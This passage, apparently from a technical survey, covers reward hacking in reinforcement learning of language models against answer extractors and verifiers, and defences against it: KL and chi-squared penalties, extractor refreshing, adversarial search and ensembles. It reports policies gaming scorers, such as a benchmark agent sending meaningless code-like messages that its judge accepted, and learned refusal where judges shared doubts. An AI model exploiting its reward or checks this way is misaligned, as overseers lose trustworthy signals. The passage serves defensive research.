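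A policy can also keep the penalty small by changing only the text that the extractor reads. An output's divergence is the sum of the divergences at each token, so changing a short final answer adds divergence at a few tokens, while changing the reasoning may add it at hundreds. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) makes this argument for training in which the policy's most common answer serves as the answer key. The policy can raise that reward with the smallest penalty by settling on one answer and leaving its reasoning unchanged. The argument is informal, but it should also apply to any pipeline that scores a boxed answer and has an error the policy can trigger by changing only the boxed text.

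### The over-optimisation curve

The standard measurements of how true reward changes with KL divergence date from 2022. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used models of the GPT-3 series and let a large "gold" reward model play the part of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its verdicts, optimised policies against the proxies, and followed the gold score. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

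R(d) = d (a − b log d),

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each proxy. The score rises, peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and then falls. By this formula, the whole gain is gone at 2.7 times the peak's distance, or 7.4 times its KL divergence. Larger proxies had a smaller *b*, so their curves fell later and more slowly. Two policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

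For best-of-*n* sampling, which keeps the one of the policy's *n* outputs with the highest proxy score, the curve was R(d) = d (a − b d). Gao and colleagues fitted it on data up to *n* = 1,000 and confirmed it up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-*n* for the same effect, so a safe limit in nats for one method can't be used for the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

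Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty and found that it did not change the gold score at a given divergence, so it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the run early. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. They set the penalty to zero in their other experiments, though they warn that the result may depend on training settings.

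These curves come from learned reward models, which give every text a graded score. A pass-or-fail extractor can behave differently. On the hard prompt with equal rewards, for example, the share of good outputs never falls as β shrinks. In the partial-credit example, it rises and then falls, as the gold score does.

A KL penalty is usually expected to help because it keeps the policy near text that the scorer grades accurately. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) makes this precise for reward models. A reward model trained on the initial policy's outputs, even with unlimited data, may not be the best available approximation for a later policy's outputs. The argument applies to an extractor only if the team tested the extractor on the reference model's outputs. If the test set came from other models, staying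 near the reference doesn't keep the policy near text for which the extractor's error rate is known.

### Errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty gives no protection when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, meaning that the chance of exceeding a value *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct). Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and study how often the error takes extreme values. They prove that in the heavy-tailed case, some policy can reach any chosen average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the reference model stays arbitrarily close to zero.

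Suppose, for example, that the chance of an error above *t* is 1/t³. A policy can raise the frequency of those outputs to 1/t and keep the relative frequencies of all other outputs the same. With *t* at 10, 100 and 1,000, the average proxy reward is between 1.3 and 1.5 higher than the reference model's, while the KL divergence falls from 0.37 to 0.08 to 0.013 nats. When *t* is 1,000, the policy produces a vastly overrated output once in a thousand times and otherwise matches the reference model, so its true reward hardly changes.

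Extraction pipelines mostly avoid this problem because their rewards are bounded, which Kwa and colleagues note is enough to rule it out. A fraction of supported claims can't exceed 1, though a count of claims is bounded only by the length limit. GRPO adds some protection because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which keeps any advantage in a group of 16 below 3.9, however large the raw score.

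Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models, on random token sequences and on text generated by Llama 7B-chat. One result was ambiguous, and the others looked light-tailed. They prove that if error and true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises the true reward without limit. Since Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall, Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and true reward are not independent in practice, and that outputs with large errors tend to be worse, as they were with the planted "python" error.

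### Chi-squared in place of KL

If KL is too lenient with rare outputs, a harsher measure might do better. The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1).

A chi-squared penalty uses the probability ratio instead of its logarithm. Raising a pattern's frequency from one in a thousand outputs to all of them produces a chi-squared divergence of 999, compared with a KL divergence of 6.9 nats.

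Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee from it. Let *r* be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the reference model's outputs, and let *g* be the gain in proxy reward divided by the proxy's standard deviation there. Then

gain in true reward / its standard deviation ≥ (g − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r.

On the hard prompt, *r* is 0.79. If the policy shifts to writing only accepted outputs, in their old proportions, the inequality guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.40. The actual rise is 0.64, from 0.02 to 0.66. If the policy instead writes only the bad accepted outputs, chi-squared is 101 rather than 34, and the guarantee drops to −0.07, so the inequality no longer rules out a fall in the true reward. KL differs less between the two cases, at 3.5 nats in the first and 4.6 in the second.

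Laidlaw and colleagues compared KL and chi-squared penalties in several environments. In one, they trained a language model on a small reward model and used a larger one as a stand-in for the true reward. The starting model scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. The 0.13 difference between the penalties is smaller than the standard deviation across the KL runs, which was 0.27. They also chose each penalty's coefficient to maximise the true reward, which a team can't observe in practice. The main comparison doesn't include an unpenalised run that stopped early, so it doesn't contradict the finding by Gao and colleagues that a penalty does no more than early stopping.

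Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider the earlier guarantee weak against the worst proxy with a given correlation. They maximise the worst-case true reward, which replaces χ² in the penalty with χ² − g². Subtracting g² removes the part of the shift that comes from favouring rewarded outputs in general and leaves the part that comes from favouring particular kinds of rewarded output. For the hard prompt with unchanged proportions, the remaining part is zero and the new bound equals the true gain of 0.64.

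Both methods require an estimate of *r*, which requires trusted scores for a sample of the reference model's outputs. A high correlation on that sample is weak evidence of a high correlation on text the reference model almost never writes. For long outputs, a few samples can have enormous probability ratios and may dominate any estimate of chi-squared.

### What recent training runs do

Recent recipes differ on whether to use a KL penalty. DAPO, a 2025 recipe for training reasoning models, leaves it out on the grounds that a policy learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. Huang and colleagues also trained without it and saw a policy learn to exploit its verifier. Zhang trained without it too, but didn't see this happen. Even without a penalty, the usual cap on each update restrains the policy somewhat. Gao and colleagues noticed that the implicit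 limit in their algorithm seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, but they didn't know why.

When a run uses a penalty, the code may not compute the one its designers intended. Exact KL is impractical to compute for long texts, so programs estimate it from sampled outputs. With *r* now standing for π_ref/π at a token, two common estimates are K1, which is −log r, and K3, which is r − 1 − log r. Both equal the true KL on average. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, examined the effects of subtracting these estimates from the reward or adding them to the loss, the quantity that training minimises directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems with an extracted boxed answer.

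| Estimate and place | Gradient matches the true KL | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | No, zero on average | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | No | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss, as in GRPO | No | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, the penalty has no effect on average whatever the value of β, so raising β tenfold would only add noise. Shah and colleagues got better models from the configuration with the correct gradient, on maths and on science questions outside the training data. They assumed a perfect verifier, so their experiments are evidence about stability and accuracy rather than exploitation.

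GRPO's usual KL penalty gives weaker protection against rare triggers than the standard formula implies. For a given preceding text, its average gradient is that of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the reverse of the intended KL(π ‖ π_ref). The reversed divergence is large when the policy stops writing what the reference model would write, but much smaller when the policy adds something new. For example, if a trigger depends on a single token with a probability of one in a million under the reference model, putting it into half of the outputs raises the intended divergence by 6.2 nats but the reversed one by only 0.7 nats.

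### Choosing a reference, a price and a stopping point

The team should have tested the extractor on the reference model's outputs. Before training, it can sample from the reference model, count the triggers it knows about and compute log(1/p) for each, which is the KL divergence needed to produce that trigger in every output. If a trigger doesn't appear in 1,000 samples, its probability could still be as high as 0.3%, so the team can only count on a divergence of about 5.8 nats. If the reference model often produces a trigger, the penalty gives no useful protection against it. The team can recognize this problem when the proxy reward climbs away from the reference score while the KL divergence stays small. The remedy is to repair the extractor, since a higher β would also hold back legitimate learning.

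The right β depends on the scale of the reward, and GRPO changes that scale from group to group. Because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, the reward has twice as much weight relative to the penalty when one output of 16 is accepted as when eight are. The penalty is therefore weakest on hard prompts, where false positives make up the largest share of accepted outputs. Logging KL by difficulty level would show whether the policy drifts furthest on those prompts. If β is too high, both the proxy reward and the reference score level off early, while many groups still contain good outputs that the policy could learn from.

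Instead of fixing β, a team can set a KL budget and have the program adjust β to stay within it. This makes runs easier to compare, but the budget limits how far the policy moves, not in which direction. Kwa and colleagues give a toy example in which a policy at its limit can still raise the reward by making its exploits more extreme and letting its other outputs get worse. The KL curve would then be flat while the reference score falls. An average over prompts and tokens can also hide a large shift in a few of them, so it helps to log KL separately for the extracted span and the reasoning.

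Some teams periodically replace the reference with the current policy so that the penalty doesn't halt learning. By the formula for the optimum, each reset multiplies the policy by another factor of exp(R/β), so ten rounds at β = 1 lead to the same policy as one round at β = 0.1, which produces 34% bad outputs on the hard prompt. A trigger that spread in one round also incurs a smaller penalty in the next. The divergence from the current reference stays small throughout, so only the divergence from the original model measures how far the policy has moved. It is safer to reset only to a checkpoint that still scores well under the reference scorer.

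Early stopping needs no β. The team saves checkpoints, scores them with the reference scorer and keeps the best one. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both the best and the final checkpoint, which shows how much a run lost after its peak. The stopping rule should depend on the reference score rather than a fixed number of steps or nats, because the point of failure can vary between datasets even with the same verifier, as it did for Huang and colleagues. If the reference score levels off without declining, as with the planted tolerance for near misses, early stopping can't help and the run needs a different extractor.

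## Refreshing and adversarially retraining the extractor

A KL penalty won't keep the policy away from an error that the reference model occasionally triggers, so the team has to repair the extractor. One repair is rarely enough, because the policy keeps changing and may start triggering a different error.

A team can get examples for repairing the extractor in two ways. In *refreshing*, it samples what the policy currently writes, corrects the extractor's mistakes on those samples, and retrains the extractor on the corrections. In *adversarial retraining*, it searches for outputs that the extractor overrates, whether or not the policy has begun to write them. An adversarial search can find errors before the policy's outputs trigger them, while a refresh can only correct errors that are already frequent enough to appear in a sample. However, some of the effort in an adversarial search may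 go to text that the policy would never have written.

Most published experiments retrained a verifier or a reward model, which is easier than retraining an extractor. A reward model can learn from a label marking which of two outputs is better, but to retrain an extractor, someone has to write out the claims or the final answer it should have returned.

### The refresh loop

One refresh goes as follows:

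1. Pause training, save a checkpoint and sample a few hundred outputs from the current policy.
2. Choose which outputs to label. A random part gives an unbiased error rate, and the rest can come from high-scoring or odd-looking outputs.
3. Have people or a stronger system write the correct list of items for each chosen output, without seeing the extractor's list. A labeller who sees that list first may overlook what is missing from it.
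4. Retrain the extractor on the new labels together with the old ones. If the extractor is a set of rules, edit the rules.
5. Test the new version on ordinary outputs, on failures from earlier rounds, and on new failures held back from training.
6. Rescore saved outputs from earlier checkpoints with the new version. Otherwise a jump in the reward curve could come from either the policy or the extractor.
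7. Resume training, from the current checkpoint or from an earlier one if the policy has already taken up the error.

The test in step 5 should include good outputs that resemble the bad ones. If every very short output in the newly labeled data is an empty answer, the retrained extractor might learn to return nothing for any short text. The policy would then lose its reward for concise, correct answers.

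### How often to refresh

Suppose 0.1% of outputs contain a pattern that exploits an extractor error, and each training step raises the odds of that pattern by 5%. The 5% is an assumption, chosen only to show the arithmetic. With a growth rate *g* per step, the number of steps from a share p₀ to a share p₁ is

t = [log(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − log(p₀/(1 − p₀))] / log(1 + g).

From 0.1% to 50%, that is 6.91/0.0488, or about 142 steps.

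| Training step | Outputs with the pattern | Chance that 200 random outputs include it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 18% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 90% |
| 100 | 12% | Nearly 100% |
| 142 | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| 200 | 95% | Nearly 100% |

A refresh every 200 steps comes too late. By step 200, about 41% of groups of 16 consist entirely of outputs with the pattern. If the repaired extractor gives all of these outputs zero, every advantage in those groups is zero, and they can't move the policy away from the pattern. Returning to an earlier checkpoint would be better. A refresh at step 50 would probably reveal two or three examples of the pattern. That is enough to notice the problem, but the team would have to search for more examples before retraining the extractor.

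The refresh interval should be no longer than the time between when a sample reliably shows the pattern and when the team must act. A sample of 200 random outputs has a 95% chance of showing the pattern at about step 56. If the team wants to act before the pattern reaches 10% of outputs, at about step 97, it must refresh at least every 41 steps. With 1,000 outputs per refresh, the interval could be 74 steps. The larger sample needs five times as many labels but less than doubles the interval, so small, frequent samples detect the problem with fewer labels overall.

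All of this depends on the growth rate. At 2% per step, the pattern would take 349 steps to reach half of the outputs, and at 10% about 72. A team can estimate the rate from its own logs. If a known pattern goes from 1% to 3% of outputs in 20 steps, its odds are growing by about 5.8% per step. The rate won't stay constant, since GRPO's advantages change as the pattern spreads. Gupta and Joshi cite runs in which a policy settled on a judge's error within about 170 steps. That is close to the timescale in the example, though it doesn't confirm the 5% growth rate. A team can also refresh whenever the gap between the proxy reward and the reference score starts to grow, and keep the fixed interval as an upper limit.

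### Reusing old labels with new weights

New labels are usually the most expensive part of a refresh. Ackermann and colleagues retrain a reward model without any. They keep the original pairs of outputs, which people or a stronger model have already compared, and change how much each pair counts. If π₁ is the starting model and π the current policy, a pair of outputs *y* and *y′* gets the weight

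w = π(y) π(y′) / (π₁(y) π₁(y′)).

If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting model to write *y* and twice as likely to write *y′*, the pair gets six times the weight. The reward model therefore learns mostly from the old examples that are most like the current policy's text.

For long outputs these ratios become enormous, and a few pairs would outweigh all the others. The team therefore raised the weights to the power of 0.001 in their language experiments. A pair whose weight would have been e¹⁰⁰ then counts only about 1.1 times as much as a pair with a weight of one, so the correction is very mild.

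Retraining the reward model still improved the results. On a summarisation task, a one-billion-parameter model beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary training and 73.6% of the time when the team retrained the reward model after every 100,000 samples. For a larger model trained with GRPO, the win rate rose from 64.9% to 79.8%. On a chatbot task, the gains were only about three points. The judge was the same model that had labelled the training pairs, so errors in its labels would not show up in the win rates.

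Much of the gain may come from updating the KL penalty rather than from retraining the extractor. At each refresh, the method also replaces the penalty's reference model with the current policy, which lets the policy move further. In a comparison with one run per variant, ordinary training reached 59.6%, updating the KL reference alone reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Updating the reference therefore accounted for about two thirds of the improvement. Tuning the strength of an ordinary KL penalty did not match the full method.

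More frequent retraining made the results worse. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this is because their algorithm, PPO, uses a second network to predict rewards, and this network has to start again whenever the reward model changes. GRPO has no such network, so it may tolerate shorter intervals between retrainings.

A team could reweight an extractor's training examples in the same way if it knew how probable each text was under the model that wrote it. But reweighting can only emphasise failures that are already in the old labelled data. If the starting model writes a pattern once in a million outputs, a few thousand examples will almost certainly not include it.

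### Updating the scorer at every step

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, update a reward model throughout training, using new labels that require no further human work. Their policy is a judge that reads two answers, writes a critique and names the better answer. Even strong models often named the right answer for bad reasons, so the team also rewarded critiques that made the same main points as a human critique.

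Only some of the prompts had human critiques. For the others, a reward model called MetaRM predicted how well the policy's critique would match a human one. At each step, the current policy wrote critiques for the prompts that had human critiques, and GPT-5-mini compared the policy's critiques with the human ones. MetaRM trained on the results of these comparisons before it scored the policy's critiques for the other prompts.

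The updated version of MetaRM stayed accurate, while a version trained only once, before the run, started out about as accurate but got steadily worse as the policy changed. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar decline in a fixed reward model that scores reasoning steps. The whole method, including the comparisons with human critiques, made each training step take 26% longer for a policy with 7 billion parameters and 17% longer for one with 32 billion.

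Fact-checking pipelines could use the same idea, because the human work is done for each prompt rather than each output. Once someone has listed the relevant facts about Longwood House, a program can compare any new answer with the list and label it. The program would still need help with statements that the list doesn't cover.

The team also tried rewarding good critiques only on the prompts that had human critiques, with a plain right-or-wrong reward on the rest. The policy did worse than when every prompt got the plain reward, which Wang and colleagues attribute to conflicting signals. Using an old and a new extractor to score different prompts in the same run might cause similar trouble.

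### Keeping old failures in the training set

Retraining can undo a repair to the extractor. Once a pattern no longer earns a reward, the policy stops writing it, so it disappears from new samples. If later versions of the extractor train only on those samples, they may lose the repair, and the pattern can then earn a reward again.

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi et al., 2026) tested a remedy on a reward model while training a small model to write like GPT-5 Chat, the teacher. A discriminator learned to tell the teacher's answers from the small model's, and its score served as the reward. The usual method trains the discriminator only on the small model's latest answers. The paper's method instead draws half of each batch of 256 comparisons from a pool of the 4,096 most recent earlier ones.

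The average score for answer quality was 1.0 to 2.0 points higher than under the usual method, depending on the model and the judge. The difference was positive in all 24 combinations of model, judge and test set, although these combinations share many of the same prompts and answers. In one run of 748 steps, the discriminator did worse than chance on new answers once, compared with six times under the usual method.

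The pool covers only about 16 training steps, so it can smooth out short swings but can't protect against a failure that returns after several hundred steps. A team that retrains an extractor can keep every labelled failure, and it has a better reason to do so, because a correct list of the claims in a text stays correct whichever model wrote the text. In Ma and colleagues' setting, the pool adds some bias because an old answer by the small model counts as a negative example even if it was as good as the teacher's.

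### Searching for outputs that score too high

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use reinforcement learning to find the failures of a reward model. They train a separate policy to produce text that the target model overrates. Since they don't know the true reward, they compare the target's score R₁ with the score R₂ of a second reward model. With both on a common scale, the search policy earns

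R₁ − λR₂, as long as R₁ is above the average for ordinary outputs,

where λ is usually greater than 1. With λ = 2, a text with scores of 2 and −1 earns 4, while a text that both models rate at 2 earns −2. The search therefore looks for strong disagreement and avoids errors that the two models share.

The team ran the search on three then-leading reward models and succeeded more than 80% of the time. For example, the models gave high scores to text without punctuation and to answers interrupted by random text.

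In the retraining experiments, the team paired each text found by the search with an ordinary output and marked the ordinary one as better. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original training data and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds of this, the same search no longer succeeded, and policies could train against the new reward model for three times as many steps without visible reward hacking.

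Nobody checked the labels one by one, because the method assumes that a text with such extreme disagreement is bad. An experiment with a "gold" reward model as the true reward supports this assumption, but only for extreme cases. Disagreement correlated with quality at −0.70 on texts found by the search but only −0.05 on ordinary outputs, where automatic labels based on disagreement would have been close to random.

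Two full pipelines could replace the two reward models in a search of this kind, but they need different extractors. If both use the same one, they will never disagree about a false claim it drops. The labelling shortcut doesn't work here, since someone still has to write the correct list of claims for each text the search finds.

Finishing a search for errors also proves little about other errors. Gupta and Joshi report that retraining a judge on discovered failures kept the earlier collapses from recurring, but that a new search could still find failures in the retrained judge.

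### An extractor trained against the policy

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to retraining an extractor during a run. The policy writes a biography, and a second model, the critic, picks out one fact that is likely to be wrong. FActScore checks this fact against Wikipedia. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the fact is wrong, the policy gets 1 if it is right, and the other model gets 0. Both models train on these rewards, so the critic adapts to the kinds of mistakes the policy currently makes.

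An ordinary extractor loses nothing when it skips a false claim, but the critic loses its own reward.

Wu and colleagues compared their critic-based method with one that checks every fact. In eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, 88.9% of facts were correct with the critic and 86.7% with full checking. The critic method used 77,000 checks, compared with 439,000 for full checking. Its biographies had slightly fewer correct facts (24.3 compared with 25.1) and fewer wrong ones (3.0 compared with 3.8). They also report that a critic that keeps training works better than a fixed one.

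However, the test covered only 50 people, and FActScore, which did not change during training, supplied both the training signal and the final grade. If FActScore wrongly passes some kind of false claim, the critic gets no reward for pointing to such claims and will learn to ignore them, while the policy still gets its full reward.

Some teams update the criteria but not the model that applies them. *DR Tulu* (2025), a recipe for training research assistants, uses "evolving rubrics". During training, a language model writes new criteria based on the policy's current outputs, including some that penalise bad habits in them. This could help with one-sided rubrics like the medical ones described earlier, but not with a judge that misreads the criteria.

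### Repairing a verifier by hand

A repair doesn't always require retraining. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a small case from the benchmark of the same name, which tests AI agents that use simulated phone apps. The benchmark's verifier compares the agent's actions with a reference solution, and a language model judges free text such as the content of a message.

When the team used this verifier as a reward, the policy learned to exploit an error in tasks where only the final message counted. It sent messages full of increasingly complex code-like text with no meaningful answer, and the judge accepted them. The team added a check on message style that works the same way for every task. The check stopped the exploit in later experiments, and the team reports that it prevented further reward hacking. The team gives no figures for how often the exploit occurred or how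 long the later runs lasted.

The team also tests its verifier by altering correct solutions in ways that should or shouldn't change the verdict. Froger and colleagues point out that such tests catch only the behaviour their designers anticipated. The verifier has a precision of 0.99 on 450 human-labelled runs, but those runs came from agents built on a range of models, apparently not from a policy trained against the verifier. The team needed a training run to find this error. After the repair, the messages that caused the error belong in the permanent test set, along with some legitimate messages that contain code, which a style check might wrongly reject.

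### What labels cost and what they miss

Refreshing the extractor with 200 outputs every 40 steps requires labelling 5,000 outputs over 1,000 steps. If each step uses 512 outputs, that is about 1% of the run's outputs. At ten minutes per output, which is a guess, the labelling would take more than 800 hours. If a stronger language model labelled nine tenths of the outputs, people would need about 83 hours to label the rest. That may still be preferable to having a trusted scorer take over every second training step, as the planted "python" error required.

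An extractor retrained on a language model's labels can keep missing the claims that the model misses, and more labels from that model won't fix this. Suppose an extractor drops 100 false claims in a sample. A stronger model finds 80 of them and misses the 20 with the vaguest wording. After retraining, the extractor returns claims like the 80 but still skips claims like the 20. A test set labelled by the stronger model shows almost no remaining error, while training against the extractor now favours the vague wording more than before.

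MetaRM's labels came from comparisons by GPT-5-mini, which were right 86% of the time in a test on 49 critiques that people had labelled. Updating MetaRM at every step therefore kept it close to labels that were wrong in about one case in seven. Wang and colleagues measured MetaRM's accuracy against comparisons by another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could make some of the same mistakes.

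Spending more computation on each label can help. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek-AI retrained a verifier of mathematical proofs as its proof-writing model improved. To label difficult new proofs, it ran the verifier many times and used further passes to check whether the reported faults were real. Repetition removes random mistakes, but a mistake that the verifier makes every time will survive. (This verifier reads whole proofs, so the result says little about extraction.)

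An update that brings in no outside information is weaker still. Gupta and Joshi describe training in which the reward is the model's own confidence in its answer. A policy exploited a frozen version of this scorer after about 100 steps. A version updated with the policy held up for 150 steps, but this kind of reward also collapsed in longer runs by other teams. People should therefore label at least some of the highest-scoring outputs in each round, and the reference scorer shouldn't be the model that writes the training labels.

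### Whether the loop settles

Every refresh changes the reward, and the policy then changes its text in response. The new extractor may be out of date as soon as training resumes, and this cycle could repeat indefinitely.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied this problem for any model whose predictions affect the data it will see next. They proved that repeated retraining settles if

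ε < m/L.

Here ε limits how far the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. *L* measures how quickly the gradient of the training loss can change, and *m* measures how strongly the loss curves upwards around its minimum. When the condition holds, each round multiplies the distance to the final state by at most ε*L*/*m*. With a factor of 0.5, about 3% of the initial distance remains after five rounds.

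In a simple example, *m* and *L* both equal 1. Suppose the team limits how many claims an extractor reads, and at each refresh sets the limit to the average number of claims in the current outputs. The policy then writes 10 claims plus half of the limit. Starting from 10, the limit rises to 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and approaches 20. If the policy instead writes 10 claims plus 1.1 times the limit, the limit rises to 21, about 33 and about 46, and keeps growing.

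The proof doesn't cover a real training run, because a neural network's loss doesn't have the required shape and the policy's next outputs depend on its whole training history as well as on the current extractor. But the condition suggests that fewer policy updates between refreshes and a stronger KL penalty should help, since both reduce how far the outputs can move in response to a new extractor. Keeping old examples in the extractor's training set should also help, since it reduces how much the extractor changes.

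Even if the retraining loop converges, the policy's outputs could be worse than they would have been with a different extractor. Retraining stops changing the extractor once it fits the outputs that it leads the policy to write, whether or not those outputs are good.

A team can check for cycles by testing each new extractor version on all earlier failures and by scoring the current policy with all earlier versions. If old failures return, the training set probably needs more of the old examples. If each round uncovers as many serious new failures as the one before, further refreshes are unlikely to solve the problem, and the team may do better to change what the extractor reads. For example, it could require the policy to list its claims in a fixed format and give no credit for anything outside the list.

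## Combining several extractors

A refresh replaces one extractor with another, so the reward still depends on one extractor's errors at a time. A team can also run several extractors side by side and combine their results. An output that benefits from an error in one extractor then gets less reward, or none, unless it also benefits from errors in the others. How much this helps depends on the combining rule and on how often the extractors make the same mistake.

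### Rules for combining verdicts

Suppose that each extractor, together with its verifier, accepts 95% of good outputs and 5% of bad ones, and that their errors are independent. The last column is for a hard prompt on which 2% of the policy's outputs are good.

| Rule | False positives | Recall | Bad share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One extractor | 5% | 95% | 72% |
| Majority of three | 0.7% | 99.3% | 26% |
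| All three must accept | 0.0125% | 86% | 0.7% |
| Either of two may accept | 9.8% | 99.8% | 83% |
| One of three, chosen at random | 5% | 95% | 72% |

Taking a majority vote of three extractors lowers both false positives and false negatives. Requiring all three to accept an output almost eliminates false positives but rejects one good output in seven. Accepting an output if either of two extractors accepts it lowers false negatives but raises false positives. Choosing one of the three at random for each training step leaves both rates unchanged, but a trick that works on only one of them is rewarded on only a third of the steps.

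Youden's index *J* would favour the wrong rule here, since it is 0.90 for one extractor and 0.86 for unanimity.

A rule-based check backed by a model, such as the hybrid verifier of Huang and colleagues, accepts an answer if either part accepts it. This works well only if the model rarely accepts wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a rule-based maths checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. If their errors were independent, accepting an answer when either accepts it would wrongly reject only 1.7% of correct answers, but would let through every wrong answer that the model accepts. Under the same assumption, requiring both to accept would remove the false positives but wrongly reject about 25% of correct answers.

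For training, the stricter rule is often the better choice. *Debate as Reward* (2026) describes a reward built from several language models for training a policy to propose research ideas. The reward's designers explicitly accepted lower recall in return for higher precision. They tried more than 50 ways of prompting the judge and concluded that better prompts alone did not eliminate exploitation.

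### Rules for combining graded scores

When extractors return scores between 0 and 1, a team can combine them by taking the average, the median, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the spread. For example, if three extractors give a bad output 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and each gives a better output 0.55, the better output scores 0.55 under every rule. The bad output ranks higher by the average (0.60), but lower by the median (0.50), the lowest score (0.40), and the average minus one standard deviation (0.38). The last two rules reduce false positives but underrate good outputs on which the extractors disagree. With pass-or-fail verdicts, taking the lowest score means that an output passes only if every extractor passes it.

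Penalizing disagreement between extractors can backfire when their verdicts are pass-or-fail. If one of three extractors accepts an output, the average verdict is 0.33 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so subtracting the standard deviation from the average gives a score of −0.14. An output that all three reject scores 0, so GRPO would push the policy away from disputed outputs and towards plainly bad ones. Subtracting a smaller multiple of the standard deviation avoids this.

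The scores also need a common scale. If one extractor is always 0.3 stricter than the others, the lowest score is nearly always its score, so the team is in effect using only that extractor.

### Nine judges that count as two

Extractors rarely err independently. If *n* extractors have errors of equal variance and an average pairwise correlation *r*, averaging them reduces the variance of the error only as much as

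n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

independent extractors would. At r = 0.44, nine extractors count as 9/4.52, or about two. Adding more can never bring the number above 1/r, which is 2.3.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine language models from seven families. In the main test, each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as an error when it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. The correlation between two judges' errors, *r*, averaged 0.39, so the nine judges had 2.18 effective votes. In another test, where the judges chose the better of two answers, *r* was 0.44 and they had 1.99 effective votes.

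A majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs. The best single judge scored 71.8%, but a team can identify that judge only if it already has correct labels. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right on about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Weighting the judges by their accuracy, or estimating each one's error rates from the votes, closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

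To calculate the false-positive rate under unanimity, the team needs to know how often all the extractors fail together. The number of effective votes doesn't show this, because it describes the variance of an average. Suppose the three extractors in the first table share a single verdict in 44% of cases and judge independently in the rest, giving a correlation of 0.44. Compared with fully independent extractors, false positives rise from 0.0125% to 2.2% under unanimity and from 0.7% to 2.6% under a majority. On the hard prompt, more than half of the accepted outputs would be bad under either rule. Requiring nine extractors to agree would not help, because the shared verdicts alone contribute 2.2%.

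### Why training erodes the benefit

Training makes the errors of different extractors more correlated, just as it does for the errors of different stages. Suppose each of three extractors accepts 5% of bad outputs: 4% contain a trick that fools only that extractor, and 1% contain a trick that fools all three. The correlation between any two extractors' errors on bad outputs is then 0.16, so the three are equivalent to about 2.3 independent extractors.

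When all three extractors must agree, the only trick that training rewards is one that fools all of them. If training makes outputs with that trick 100 times as common relative to other bad outputs, their share of bad outputs rises from 1% to 50%. The correlation between the extractors' errors then rises to 0.92, which makes the three extractors equivalent to 1.06 independent ones. A test on the original outputs would still give a figure of 2.3.

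False negatives that extractors share also remain when the extractors are combined. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) used language-model judges as the reward and found that the trained model learned to refuse when the judges shared a doubt. Combining the judges into a jury did not remove the problem.

A team choosing an additional extractor should consider which errors would remain, as well as how many. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) compared verifier repairs that each removed the same number of errors, and found that true accuracy after training differed by up to 38 percentage points. Training amplified tricks that worked on many prompts and suppressed those that worked on few. An extra extractor that catches one widely usable trick may therefore help more than one that catches many isolated mistakes.

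### Reward-model ensembles in 2023

The first detailed experiments combined reward models rather than extractors. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They followed Gao and colleagues' setup, which uses a larger reward model as the true reward, but flipped 25% of the labels in the harder condition. They compared three ways to combine the five scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

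With best-of-*n* sampling, the two cautious rules prevented the true reward from falling, but the plain average did not prevent this when labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the fall but needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which held back learning considerably. Four or five reward models did better than three, with little difference between four and five.

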